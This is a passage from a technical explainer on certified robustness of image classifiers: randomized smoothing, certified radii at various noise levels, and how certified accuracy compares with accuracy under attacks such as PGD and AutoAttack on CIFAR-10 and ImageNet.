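Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal random number falls with probability p. In the worst case, a flat boundary separates the noisy copies that are classified correctly from the rest. If p is 96%, that boundary is about 1.75 standard deviations from the picture, and an attacker has to move the picture that far before half of the copies are misclassified.

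With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.25, giving the same answer with probability p = 96% across noisy copies of an image is just enough to cover a budget of 2/255 on CIFAR-10. Covering 8/255 requires a length of 1.74, or seven standard deviations, which needs a p too close to 1 to confirm by sampling. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the guarantee at 99.9% confidence reaches a length of only about 0.95. Raising σ to 1 would solve that problem, but noise that strong obscures images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1.

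On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed 49% accuracy against changes of length up to 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, raised the guaranteed accuracy to 71% by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before an ordinary classifier labeled the picture.

On CIFAR-10, the accuracy guaranteed against any perturbation of a given size is well below the accuracy measured under attacks of that size. For perturbations of length 0.5, Cohen and colleagues guaranteed about 43%, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50 of Ilyas and colleagues scored 70.90% under PGD. Wang, Pang and colleagues later reached 84.86% under AutoAttack using synthetic training images. For changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) reports a guaranteed accuracy of about 40% and a clean accuracy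 of about 55%. The best result under attack on RobustBench is 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%.

Loose proofs explain only part of the difference. For the small five-layer network on RobustBench, the proof is nearly exact, but the network is weak. Designing a network so that a proof is possible restricts what it can learn. The networks with the best tested scores are too large and irregular for exact proofs.

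The gap between guaranteed accuracy and accuracy under attack is smaller for perturbations of up to 2/255. Sehwag and colleagues guaranteed 66.2% accuracy by training with synthetic images, and Tsipras and colleagues' network, trained without them, scored 69.92% under the PGD attack.

A guarantee also does not cover changes outside its budget. A sticker of 5 by 5 pixels that alters each of its 75 values by 0.5 makes a change of length 4.3, far beyond a guarantee that covers lengths up to 0.5.
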